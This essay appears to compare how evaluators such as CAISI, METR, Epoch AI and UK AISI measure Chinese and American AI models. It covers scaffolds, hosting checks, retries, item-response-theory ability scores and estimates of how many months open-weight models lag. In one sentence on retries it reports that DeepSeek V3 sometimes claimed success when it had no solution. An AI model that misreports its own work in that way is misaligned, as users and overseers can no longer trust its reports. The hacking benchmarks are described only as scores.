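CAISI tests every model with the same plain agent, while METR picks a scaffold for each model from candidates such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. Both are reasonable ways to make a comparison fair, but they measure different things.

CAISI's rule is better for ranking models, because a difference in scores can't come from one model having a better agent. METR's rule is better for finding out what a model could do if someone worked to get the most out of it. This is usually the more important question about a dangerous ability, because people who misuse an open-weight model won't restrict themselves to the evaluator's scaffold.

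A common scaffold can favour models whose developers trained them with similar tools. Epoch AI's current SWE-bench agent has a file editor in Anthropic's style and a tool for changing files in OpenAI's style. Epoch chose these because they belong to the two leading interfaces for coding models and other developers often adopt them. A Chinese model trained with different tools therefore starts at a disadvantage. The programmer Simon Willison says that a SWE-bench leaderboard that uses the same prompt for every model compares them fairly but doesn't measure the quality of the agents people actually use.

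The results from CAIS suggest that a plain scaffold can also exaggerate gaps. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.4 mini by 12 points in Terminus-2 but by only 4 in Codex. CAISI found GPT-5.4 mini about as good as V4 Pro on both of its software tests, so V4 Pro might also narrow its gap in a richer scaffold. It might narrow it less than GPT-5.4 mini did, since OpenAI built Codex for its own models. Testing this would require running V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in both kinds of scaffold.

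Chinese models don't always trail when all models run in the same scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard uses a small agent called mini-SWE-agent for all its leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, the August version of V4 Pro 96.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. FlowHunt lists the same 96.4% for V4 Pro without naming the version, which explains why the figure looked so high beside DeepSeek's 80.6% for the April preview. The three models are within four tasks on a test of 500, so the benchmark can no longer separate them, whichever scaffold an evaluator uses.

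METR's rule favours the models that get the most attention. V3 got less than other models, and DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, wasn't involved in the testing and so couldn't point out a wrong setting. METR's approach can therefore help a Chinese model a great deal, as the switch to Triframe did for V3, but still leave it further below its potential than an American model.

Epoch AI warns that an evaluator who tailors the scaffold to each model may overfit the scaffold to the test. METR uses development tasks to guard against this in its general suite. It had no such tasks for RE-Bench and did less tailoring there, so the RE-Bench results may understate the abilities of R1 and V3 more than the time horizons do.

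The most informative solution would be to publish a score from a common scaffold and a score from the best scaffold found, along with the hours spent looking for it. Epoch AI already does some of this by listing results from Claude Code and Codex beside those from its simple agent. But both products are American, and SlopCode Bench suggests Kimi models would do better in Kimi CLI.

### What CAISI's hosting check covers

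CAISI checked its hosting of V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's score. The check is useful but limited, because the benchmark asks multiple-choice questions that the model answers in one reply, without tools.

Such a check would probably catch one of the three vLLM faults, the missing marker at the start of the model's turn, because that fault disrupts any conversation and so would lower a GPQA score too. The other two faults occur only when the history contains tool calls, so a server could have both and still reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA score exactly. A server that drops the model's reasoning between steps could also reproduce it, because a one-reply test has only one step.

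GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions. At a score of 90%, the standard error of a single run is about 2 points, so a loss of that size could go unnoticed. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and it couldn't distinguish those differences from chance.

CAISI's later check on GLM-5.2 added AIME 2026, a mathematics test. Moonshot includes an earlier year's AIME in its own hosting test because long answers reveal memory faults and rounding errors in compressed weights that don't show up in short answers. Adding AIME makes CAISI's later check stronger, but the check still involves no tools.

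Even so, a serious fault in V4 Pro's tool calls is unlikely. The model solved 74% of the SWE-bench tasks as an agent, which it could hardly have done if most of its calls had failed, as Kimi K2's did at first on vLLM. A smaller fault is harder to rule out. It would do the most damage in long sessions, where the history contains many tool calls, so it might lower V4 Pro's score more on PortBench than on SWE-bench.

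CAISI could test for this without exposing its private tasks. It could send a few thousand public requests to both its own servers and DeepSeek's service and compare the tool calls, as Moonshot's verifier does for Kimi. Or it could run DeepSeek's scaffold on a public agentic benchmark and check whether it gets the same score as DeepSeek.

### Do two attempts make up the difference?

*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, which proposes running a cheap Chinese model twice, assumes that the attempts are independent. How much this assumption matters depends on how the model's successes are spread across the tasks.

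Take a model that solves half of a set of tasks. If every task is a coin toss, two attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Now suppose that the model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest. One attempt still succeeds half the time. With n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

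which is only 58% for two attempts.

| Attempts | Every task is a coin toss | Always, never and even chance, a third each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 67% |

In the second case, the model never solves more than 67% of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. An American model that solves 70% on the first try would stay ahead no matter how cheap the Chinese model was. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of about two hours closely resemble this case.

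Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A user who picks one of two attempts at random still succeeds 50% of the time. In the example with thirds, the choice matters only on the one task in six where the two attempts have different outcomes. If the user picks correctly on 80% of those tasks, the overall success rate is 55%.

Retrying looks more useful on a benchmark than it would be at work, because the benchmark's scoring program identifies the successful attempt perfectly. A programmer may have some tests but rarely a complete set, and the model's own report isn't a reliable substitute, since V3 sometimes reported success when it had no solution. Moonshot's K2 Thinking has a "Heavy Mode" that combines attempts without outside help. According to NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* page, the model works on a problem eight times in parallel, then reviews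 all eight results to produce one answer. This takes at least eight times as much work as a single attempt, and if the model always makes the same mistake, all eight results will contain it.

Kimi K2.5's price advantage over Claude Opus 4.5 also depends on the scaffold. On SlopCode Bench, Opus 4.5 achieved a core score of 58% at $2.53 per checkpoint. K2.5 achieved 40% at $0.33 in Kimi CLI, but 30% at $1.07 in Claude Code. If K2.5's attempts were independent, each checkpoint were a separate job and the user could always recognize a success, two attempts in Kimi CLI would score 64% for $0.66, which is better than Opus 4.5 at about a quarter of the price. Those assumptions are generous to K2.5, but even so, two attempts in Claude Code would score about 50% for $2.14, which is worse than Opus 4.5 and almost as expensive.

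## Combining many benchmarks into one ability score

CAISI combined DeepSeek V4 Pro's benchmark results into a single ability score of 800, compared with 1260 for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, this gap means GPT-5.5 has 12 to 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. A combined score is useful because evaluators can't run every model on every test, and because one score is easier to compare than nine benchmark results. But the size of the gap depends on which tests go into the score and how much each counts.

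### From school exams to AI models

The method comes from school testing. If one pupil scores 80% on an easy exam and another scores 60% on a hard one, the percentages don't show who is better. Item response theory (IRT) solves this by estimating each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability together. This requires some pupils to have answered questions from both exams, because their results show how much harder the second exam was.

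CAISI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, in which the chance p that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. It starts with rough guesses and predicts the result of every attempt. It then raises a model's ability if the model solves more tasks than predicted, and raises a task's difficulty if models fail it more often than predicted. It continues until the values make the observed results as probable as possible. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks this way, including older benchmarks that it no longer runs on every new model.

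METR's time horizons use the same S-shaped curve, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. CAISI's method doesn't require timing people, but the resulting scores have no natural unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

Under the Rasch model, if two AI models attempt the same tasks, their ability scores depend only on how many tasks each one solves (after weighting), not on which ones. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. A model that solves ten easy tasks and fails ten hard ones gets the same score as a model that does the reverse, though the difference matters a great deal when judging whether an agent can finish long jobs.

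### What a gap of 460 points means

In CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 gives the scale as a factor of 10 for every 400 points, which makes the multiplier 10^(460/400), or about 14. The two rules differ only by rounding, and the table uses the second.

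Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success.

| Model | Ability score | Task V4 Pro solves 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 8% | 43% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
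| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 61% | 93% | 99% |

So the same 460 points can be a difference of 51 percentage points on a hard task and only 9 on an easy one.

The margins in the table are 95% intervals. If the errors are independent, the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is between about 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are 11 to 18 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 54.

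GPT-5.4 mini's interval is probably wider because technical problems spoiled its run on ARC-AGI-2. IRT can still place a model that has no result for a test, but with less certainty. Kimi K3's hacking score is a more extreme case because it comes only from ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve writing attacks on the same piece of browser software. The score therefore leaves out other kinds of hacking, such as moving through a company network. In UK AISI and CAISI's tests, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

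### One ability for very different tasks

The formula gives each model a single ability score for all tasks, from olympiad mathematics to program translation. GPT-5.5's odds of success should therefore be about 14 times V4 Pro's on every task in the suite. The ratio is much lower on whole benchmarks, at about 5 on the hacking puzzles, 4.5 on PortBench, 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2 and only 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

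Averaging explains part of this. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so it scores 50% overall. By the figures in the table, GPT-5.5 would score 99% on the easy half and 61% on the hard half, or 80% overall. The ratio of their odds of success is 14 on every task, but only 4 for the overall scores. A ratio of 4 is close to those for PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles.

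The ratio of 1.5 on SWE-bench is harder to explain this way. It could mean that nearly all the tasks are either very easy or very hard for both models. It could also mean that GPT-5.5's lead is smaller at repairing software than elsewhere, which the formula doesn't allow. Claude Opus 4.8's scores conflict with the formula more clearly. The formula gives each model one ability, so the better model should do better on every benchmark, but Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench and lost to it by 17 points on PortBench.

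More elaborate versions of IRT estimate several abilities for each model. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. A single ability score is a fair summary when models that are good at one thing are mostly good at the rest. It is less informative about Chinese models that, like V4 Pro, match a rival in mathematics but trail it in work on a computer.

### How the weights change the gap

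CAISI gave equal weight to its five domains and, within each domain, to each benchmark. Software engineering and hacking, the two domains in which models work as agents, therefore make up 40% of the score. The rest comes from science, mathematics and abstract puzzles.

A constructed example shows how much this choice can matter. Hypothetical model C solves 80% of agentic tasks and 80% of exam questions. Model D solves 50% of the agentic tasks and 90% of the questions. If all the tasks are equally difficult, the gap in ability is

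400 × log₁₀(C's odds / D's odds)

with the odds taken from each model's weighted average.

| Weight of agentic tasks | C's average | D's average | C's lead in ability points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | −141 |
| 40% | 80% | 74% | 59 |
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 94 |
| 80% | 80% | 58% | 185 |
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 241 |

Raising the weight on agentic tasks from 40% to 80% triples C's lead, and removing those tasks puts D ahead. Someone choosing a model for agentic work should use different weights from someone choosing a mathematics tutor, and neither has much reason to use CAISI's weights.

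Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence. V4 Pro's three mathematics scores are all 96% or 97%, and GPT-5.5's range from 96% to 100%. In the Rasch model, the information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question with p = 0.96 therefore provides less than a sixth as much information as one with p = 0.5. Mathematics accounts for a fifth of the weight but only about 2% of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in average score. Hacking accounts for 39% of the gap, abstract puzzles 33%, software about 20% and science the rest.

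CAISI's score is therefore more sensitive to agentic skill than its 40% weight suggests, at least in this comparison. This is partly luck, because a harder mathematics test might have shown a larger gap, as FrontierMath did for Kimi K3, and reduced the share due to agentic work.

### The estimated hacking score

CAISI ran V4 Pro on some of the 285 hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate its results on the rest. Other models' results show how hard the remaining puzzles are, so IRT can predict V4 Pro's chance of solving each one. The average of these predictions fills in the missing part of the score.

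This is a reasonable shortcut. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* took a similar approach with more than 5,000 questions that 192 models had answered, and predicted the models' performance from 1–3% of the questions. But those questions came from safety benchmarks, where a model's results may be more regular than in long hacking sessions.

The estimate matters because CTF-Archive is the only hacking test in CAISI's table for V4 Pro, so it alone determines the score for one of the five domains. V4 Pro's average across those domains is 20 percentage points below GPT-5.5's, and its ability score is 460 points lower, so each percentage point of the average corresponds to roughly 23 points of ability. An error of 5 percentage points in the hacking score would move the average by 1 percentage point and the ability score by about 23 points, which is nearly the full margin of 28 that CAISI gives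 for V4 Pro. CAISI doesn't say how many puzzles it ran. If it ran a quarter of them, an error of 5 percentage points would be quite ordinary.

### Objections to the V4 Pro evaluation

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles private. CAISI replies that private tasks resist contamination, which is true, but readers then have to take the results on trust. In May 2026, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a longer account of its statistical method. Its July report on GLM-5.2 has a fuller appendix on the statistics but only two sentences on PortBench.

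Readers can use CAISI's published percentages to check how much the models' ranking depends on these tests, because a weighted average puts models in the same order as the Rasch model does when they all attempt the same tasks. The table leaves out the older benchmarks that CAISI also used in its fit.

| | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | 59% | 70% | 80% |
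| Science | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| **Average of the five domains** | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Average without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| Average without those two and the hacking puzzles | 84% | 85% | 89% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 whichever tests are left out, although the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13 without the private tests, and to 5 when the hacking puzzles are also left out. The comparison with Opus 4.6 depends much more on which tests are included. Without the two private tests and the partly estimated one, V4 Pro is less than a point behind, which roughly matches DeepSeek's own results. The hacking puzzles come from a public platform, so running V4 Pro on all 285 would be the easiest way for an outsider to test CAISI's conclusion.

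Interconnects objects to the inclusion of PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 in the suite. CAISI replies that it fixed the suite beforehand, but it had already evaluated several Chinese models and could have chosen kinds of tests on which they usually do badly. Nothing suggests that it did, and PortBench and hacking puzzles are obvious choices for anyone interested in autonomy.

The suite also changes between evaluations. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 two months later include ExploitBench but not ARC-AGI-2, which leaves four domains. If CAISI still weighted the domains equally, agentic work rose from 40% to 50% of the score. Ability scores from the two reports therefore aren't comparable.

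CAISI is also part of the US government, which raises a concern about bias when it compares American and Chinese models. Using the same agent and budget for every model partly addresses this concern. CAISI also published results that favour DeepSeek, including the finding that V4 Pro was usually cheaper to run than its closest American competitor.

The best evidence that CAISI didn't skew its benchmark suite is that Epoch AI, which is outside the government, got a similar result. Epoch AI's index, which combines far more benchmarks by a somewhat different method, puts the April version of V4 Pro at 149.2, next to GPT-5.4 mini at 149.3 and just below GPT-5 at 150. CAISI also found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5 and slightly above GPT-5.4 mini. The two evaluations aren't fully independent, because they share several benchmarks, and Epoch AI is also American. But a skewed suite would be unlikely to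 produce such similar results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and takes scores for the other 14 from developers' own reports. Most of those 14 are older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU.

CAISI fits its formula to individual tasks, while Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single item. The method goes back to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, though Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index is an independent product. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula as

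expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope is an addition to CAISI's formula. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. The 9 points between V4 Pro's April version and GPT-5.5 therefore multiply the odds by about 7 on ARC-AGI but only by about 2 on WeirdML.

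Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, so tests that are far too easy or too hard for it don't count toward the four.

If a model has several results on the same benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest one, whichever thinking effort or hosting company produced it. This helps keep a bad host from lowering an open-weight model's score, and CAISI's single set-up offers less protection against that. It also means the index compares scores from different scaffolds and budgets. Epoch AI lists making the scores more directly comparable as future work.

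### Where Chinese models stand on the index

The table shows Epoch AI's values as of 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals. They predate Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max.

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
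| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (general release) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 143.6–147.5 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model on the index, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. That is closer than average, since Epoch AI had earlier found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January 2026. The intervals for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max overlap so much that their order could easily be wrong.

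V4 Pro gained 6 points on the index between April and August, while its score on DeepSWE, one of the index's benchmarks, rose by 50 percentage points. If DeepSeek achieved the DeepSWE gain by training on similar tasks, the index overstates how much the model improved in general. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do, in which case the index understates the gap between open-weight and closed models.

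### How much of the index measures autonomy

Roughly 16 of the 59 benchmarks, or a little over a quarter, require a model to act in a computing environment. These include SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and METR's time horizons. The share rises to about a third without the 13 old question-and-answer tests, which barely distinguish today's models, but it is still somewhat below CAISI's 40%.

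The general index also includes almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate version for that field, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. Another version, for software engineering, keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but recalculates each model's capability from its software results alone. If a model's software score is lower than its general score, the general index overstates its programming ability.

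METR's measurements are a more direct check. The table pairs the three most capable Chinese models that METR has tested on its Time Horizon 1.0 suite with American models that have similar ECI values.

| Chinese model | ECI | 50% horizon | American model | ECI | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 18 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 30 min |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 142.0 | 32 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 56 min |
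| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 58 min | o3 | 147.1 | 94 min |

In each pair, the American model's horizon is 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as the Chinese model's. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so the differences in ECI explain only a small part of the gap in horizons.

There are only three pairs, and each horizon could be off by a factor of two. The size of the differences also depends on which models are paired. OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.7 and a horizon of 41 minutes, which makes R1-0528 look less unusual, and o1-preview has a higher ECI than V3 but a horizon only 4 minutes longer. Still, all the differences are in the same direction, which suggests that a time horizon estimated for a Chinese model from its ECI, using a line fitted to American models, will probably be somewhat too long.

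## What it means to be months behind

Kimi K3 scored about 5 points below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, but few readers know how big a difference that is, so most people who compare American and Chinese models convert it into months. One commentator's calculations for K3 range from just over one month to eleven, depending on the index and the definition of lag.

### Three ways to count the months

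The same-score lag measures how long ago the leading group had the ability that a follower has just reached. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

same-score lag = D − T

where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any leading model had at least the follower's score. Leading models arrive in jumps, so a follower usually scores between two of them. Counting from the one just above it, as this formula does, gives a shorter lag than counting from the one just below.

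The trend-line lag smooths out the jumps. The evaluator fits one line to the leader's best scores over time and another to the follower's, then measures the horizontal distance between them. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With straight lines,

trend-line lag = gap in points / leader's speed

The catch-up time is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's leading score. It uses the same gap but depends on the follower's speed:

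catch-up time = gap in points / follower's speed

The three can differ a lot, as a small made-up example shows.

| Month | Leader's new model | Follower's new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 |
| 6 | 109 | 98 |
| 12 | 118 | 104 |

In month 12 the follower scores 104. The first leading model to reach that level came out in month 6, so the same-score lag is 6 months. The leader gains 1.5 points a month, the follower gains 1, and they are 14 points apart. The trend-line lag is therefore 14 / 1.5, or 9.3 months, and the catch-up time is 14 / 1, or 14 months.

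If the leader had been gaining 3 points a month, the same 14-point gap would be a trend-line lag of only 4.7 months, even though the follower would be no closer in ability. Something similar has happened with real models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An 8-point gap is a lag of 16 months at the slower rate and about 7 months at the faster one.

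For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated all three lags from a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. The same-score lag was 4.4 months, or 5.3 months if counted from the model just below K3. The trend-line lag was 6.1 months. The Chinese trend line would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, almost 8 months after K3's release and 11 months after Mythos Preview's. The 11-month figure is scaling01's "forward-looking gap", which has a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. This forecast is the least reliable of the three estimates, partly because scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

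### Where METR's seven months came from

METR's report on DeepSeek-R1 said that open-weight models performed about as well as the best models "from 7 months ago". METR didn't name the model or the dates behind this figure. Its closest comparison was with OpenAI's o1-preview, which R1 slightly outperformed, but the dates for that comparison give a shorter gap. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, a little over four months before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and nearly six months before METR published its report on 5 March.

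The table shows what other reference models would give.

| Reference model | Release | Months to R1's release | Months to METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 20 June 2024 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 22 October 2024 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The June version of Claude fits the seven-month figure exactly if METR measured the gap up to R1's release. It also fits if METR counted back seven months from its report to early August 2024, when that Claude was the best model METR had compared with DeepSeek's. Either way, the June Claude is an odd comparison for R1, since METR had found it level with V3. METR may have meant the figure to cover V3 as well, since its sentence refers to open-weight models in general, but this is a guess.

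A strict same-score lag would be only three months, because R1 had already passed o1-preview and the earliest model still ahead of it was the October Claude, released three months before R1. But the October Claude was far ahead of R1, so three months understates DeepSeek's lag. Four months is the fairest figure for R1 at its release, and six months is the fairest for the day METR published.

### The published estimates

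Some estimates of the lag compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The choice matters most for the early years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months over nearly the same period. Before mid-2024, the leading open-weight models were often Llama models from Meta, an American company. Since then, the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the two comparisons have given similar results.

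Epoch AI's later figure of four months depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random redraws of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by the frontier's speed of 14 points a year gives a similar lag of seven months.

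CAISI's eight months, in contrast, is the usual distance between two trend lines. V4 Pro's results happened to match that figure, since CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. But V4 Pro was only the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. If CAISI had also tested K2.6, its figure for China might have been somewhat lower.

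UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, but it measures only hacking. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On simulated network attacks, which are longer and closer to a test of autonomy, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the hacking frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on these attacks was therefore more than seven months, which the overall range doesn't include. UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence.

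*Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's work, includes two newer figures. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier put the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

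| Date | Source | Comparison | Measure | Method | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | METR | Open-weight vs all | Autonomous tasks | Not stated | 7 |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight vs all | General index | Average since 2023 | 3 |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro vs best models | Reasoning | Own estimate | 3–6 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese vs American | 16 benchmarks | Trend lines | 8 |
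| May 2026 | Ihle | Open-weight vs closed | 9 public tests | Same score | 4–6 |
| May 2026 | Ihle | Open-weight vs closed | 8 private tests | Same score | 8–10 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight vs closed | General index | Same score, near-ties count | 4 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 vs closed | Artificial Analysis index | Same score | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight vs closed | Hacking | Nearest match | 4–7 |
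| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 vs American | Epoch AI's general index | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight vs closed | Furniture assembly | Not stated in the list | About 7 |
| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight vs closed | Cybersecurity index | Same score | 6–7 |

Only METR's figure comes entirely from a test of autonomous work, and it is the oldest and least well explained. Most of the others come from hacking tests or from broad indexes in which agentic tasks are a minority.

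### Which choices move the answer most

The size of each effect is easiest to see by changing one choice at a time for the same model. For example, changing the date of the count adds 1.4 months to R1's lag behind o1-preview, and changing the reference model moves its lag at release from 3.0 months to 7.0.

Measurement error makes it uncertain how many months Kimi K2 Thinking is behind. METR estimates its 50% horizon at 58 minutes. Among the American models METR had measured on the same suite, o3 was the first to reach that length, 6.7 months before K2 Thinking came out. With METR's usual margin of a factor of two, the true horizon lies between 29 and 116 minutes. The lag would be 12.5 months at the low end, which the October 2024 Claude was the first American model to reach, and 3.0 months at the high end, which GPT-5 was the first to reach.

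That range is too wide for comparing models tested on the same suite, because they share some of the error. If accounting for the shared error reduced the margin to half a doubling each way, that would be about 2.7 months at METR's doubling time of 165 days for that suite. The lag would then be roughly four to nine months, which still covers nearly every estimate in the table above.

Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon changes K2 Thinking's lag by less than two months. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, just short of the 15 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 8.4 months earlier. Even this difference overstates the effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is 56 minutes, so if K2 Thinking's 50% horizon had been three minutes shorter, the lag would have been 8.4 months at both success rates.

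Mixing scores from different sources distorts the lag because the sources use different scaffolds. Moonshot reported that K2 Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a level Claude Opus 4 had passed 5.5 months earlier by its own developer's score. If CAISI's 56.2% replaces Moonshot's figure but the American developers' figures stay the same, Claude 3.7 Sonnet becomes the first model to have scored above K2 Thinking, and the lag grows to 8.4 months.

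The choice of benchmark makes a much larger difference. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, four months on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, about seven months on WeirdML, and a year on SimpleBench's trick questions.

| Choice | Model | Change | Lag in months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Kimi K2 Thinking | Horizon of 116 min → 29 min | 3.0 → 12.5 | 9.5 |
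| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index → SimpleBench | 3.4 → 12 | 9 |
| Definition | Kimi K3 | Same-score → forward-looking | 4.4 → 11 | 7 |
| Reference model | DeepSeek-R1 | October Claude → June Claude | 3.0 → 7.0 | 4 |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot's score → CAISI's | 5.5 → 8.4 | 3 |
| Meaning of "caught up" | Best open-weight models | Near-ties count → higher score needed | 4 → 6 | 2 |
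| Success rate | Kimi K2 Thinking | 50% → 80% | 6.7 → 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Date | DeepSeek-R1 | Release → METR's report | 4.3 → 5.7 | 1.4 |

The table's order is rough because the examples come from different models. SimpleBench is hardly relevant to autonomy, and without it the benchmark effect for GLM-5.2 falls to about four months. The effect of the date has no upper limit, since a lag measured up to the present grows every day until the follower releases something better. The top half of the table is more dependable. The choice of benchmark and definition can change how close or distant a Chinese model looks far more than arguments about success rates can.

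### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from UK AISI, because it compared models from different years on the same 70 short hacking tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. In 2026, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to five months behind on these tasks.

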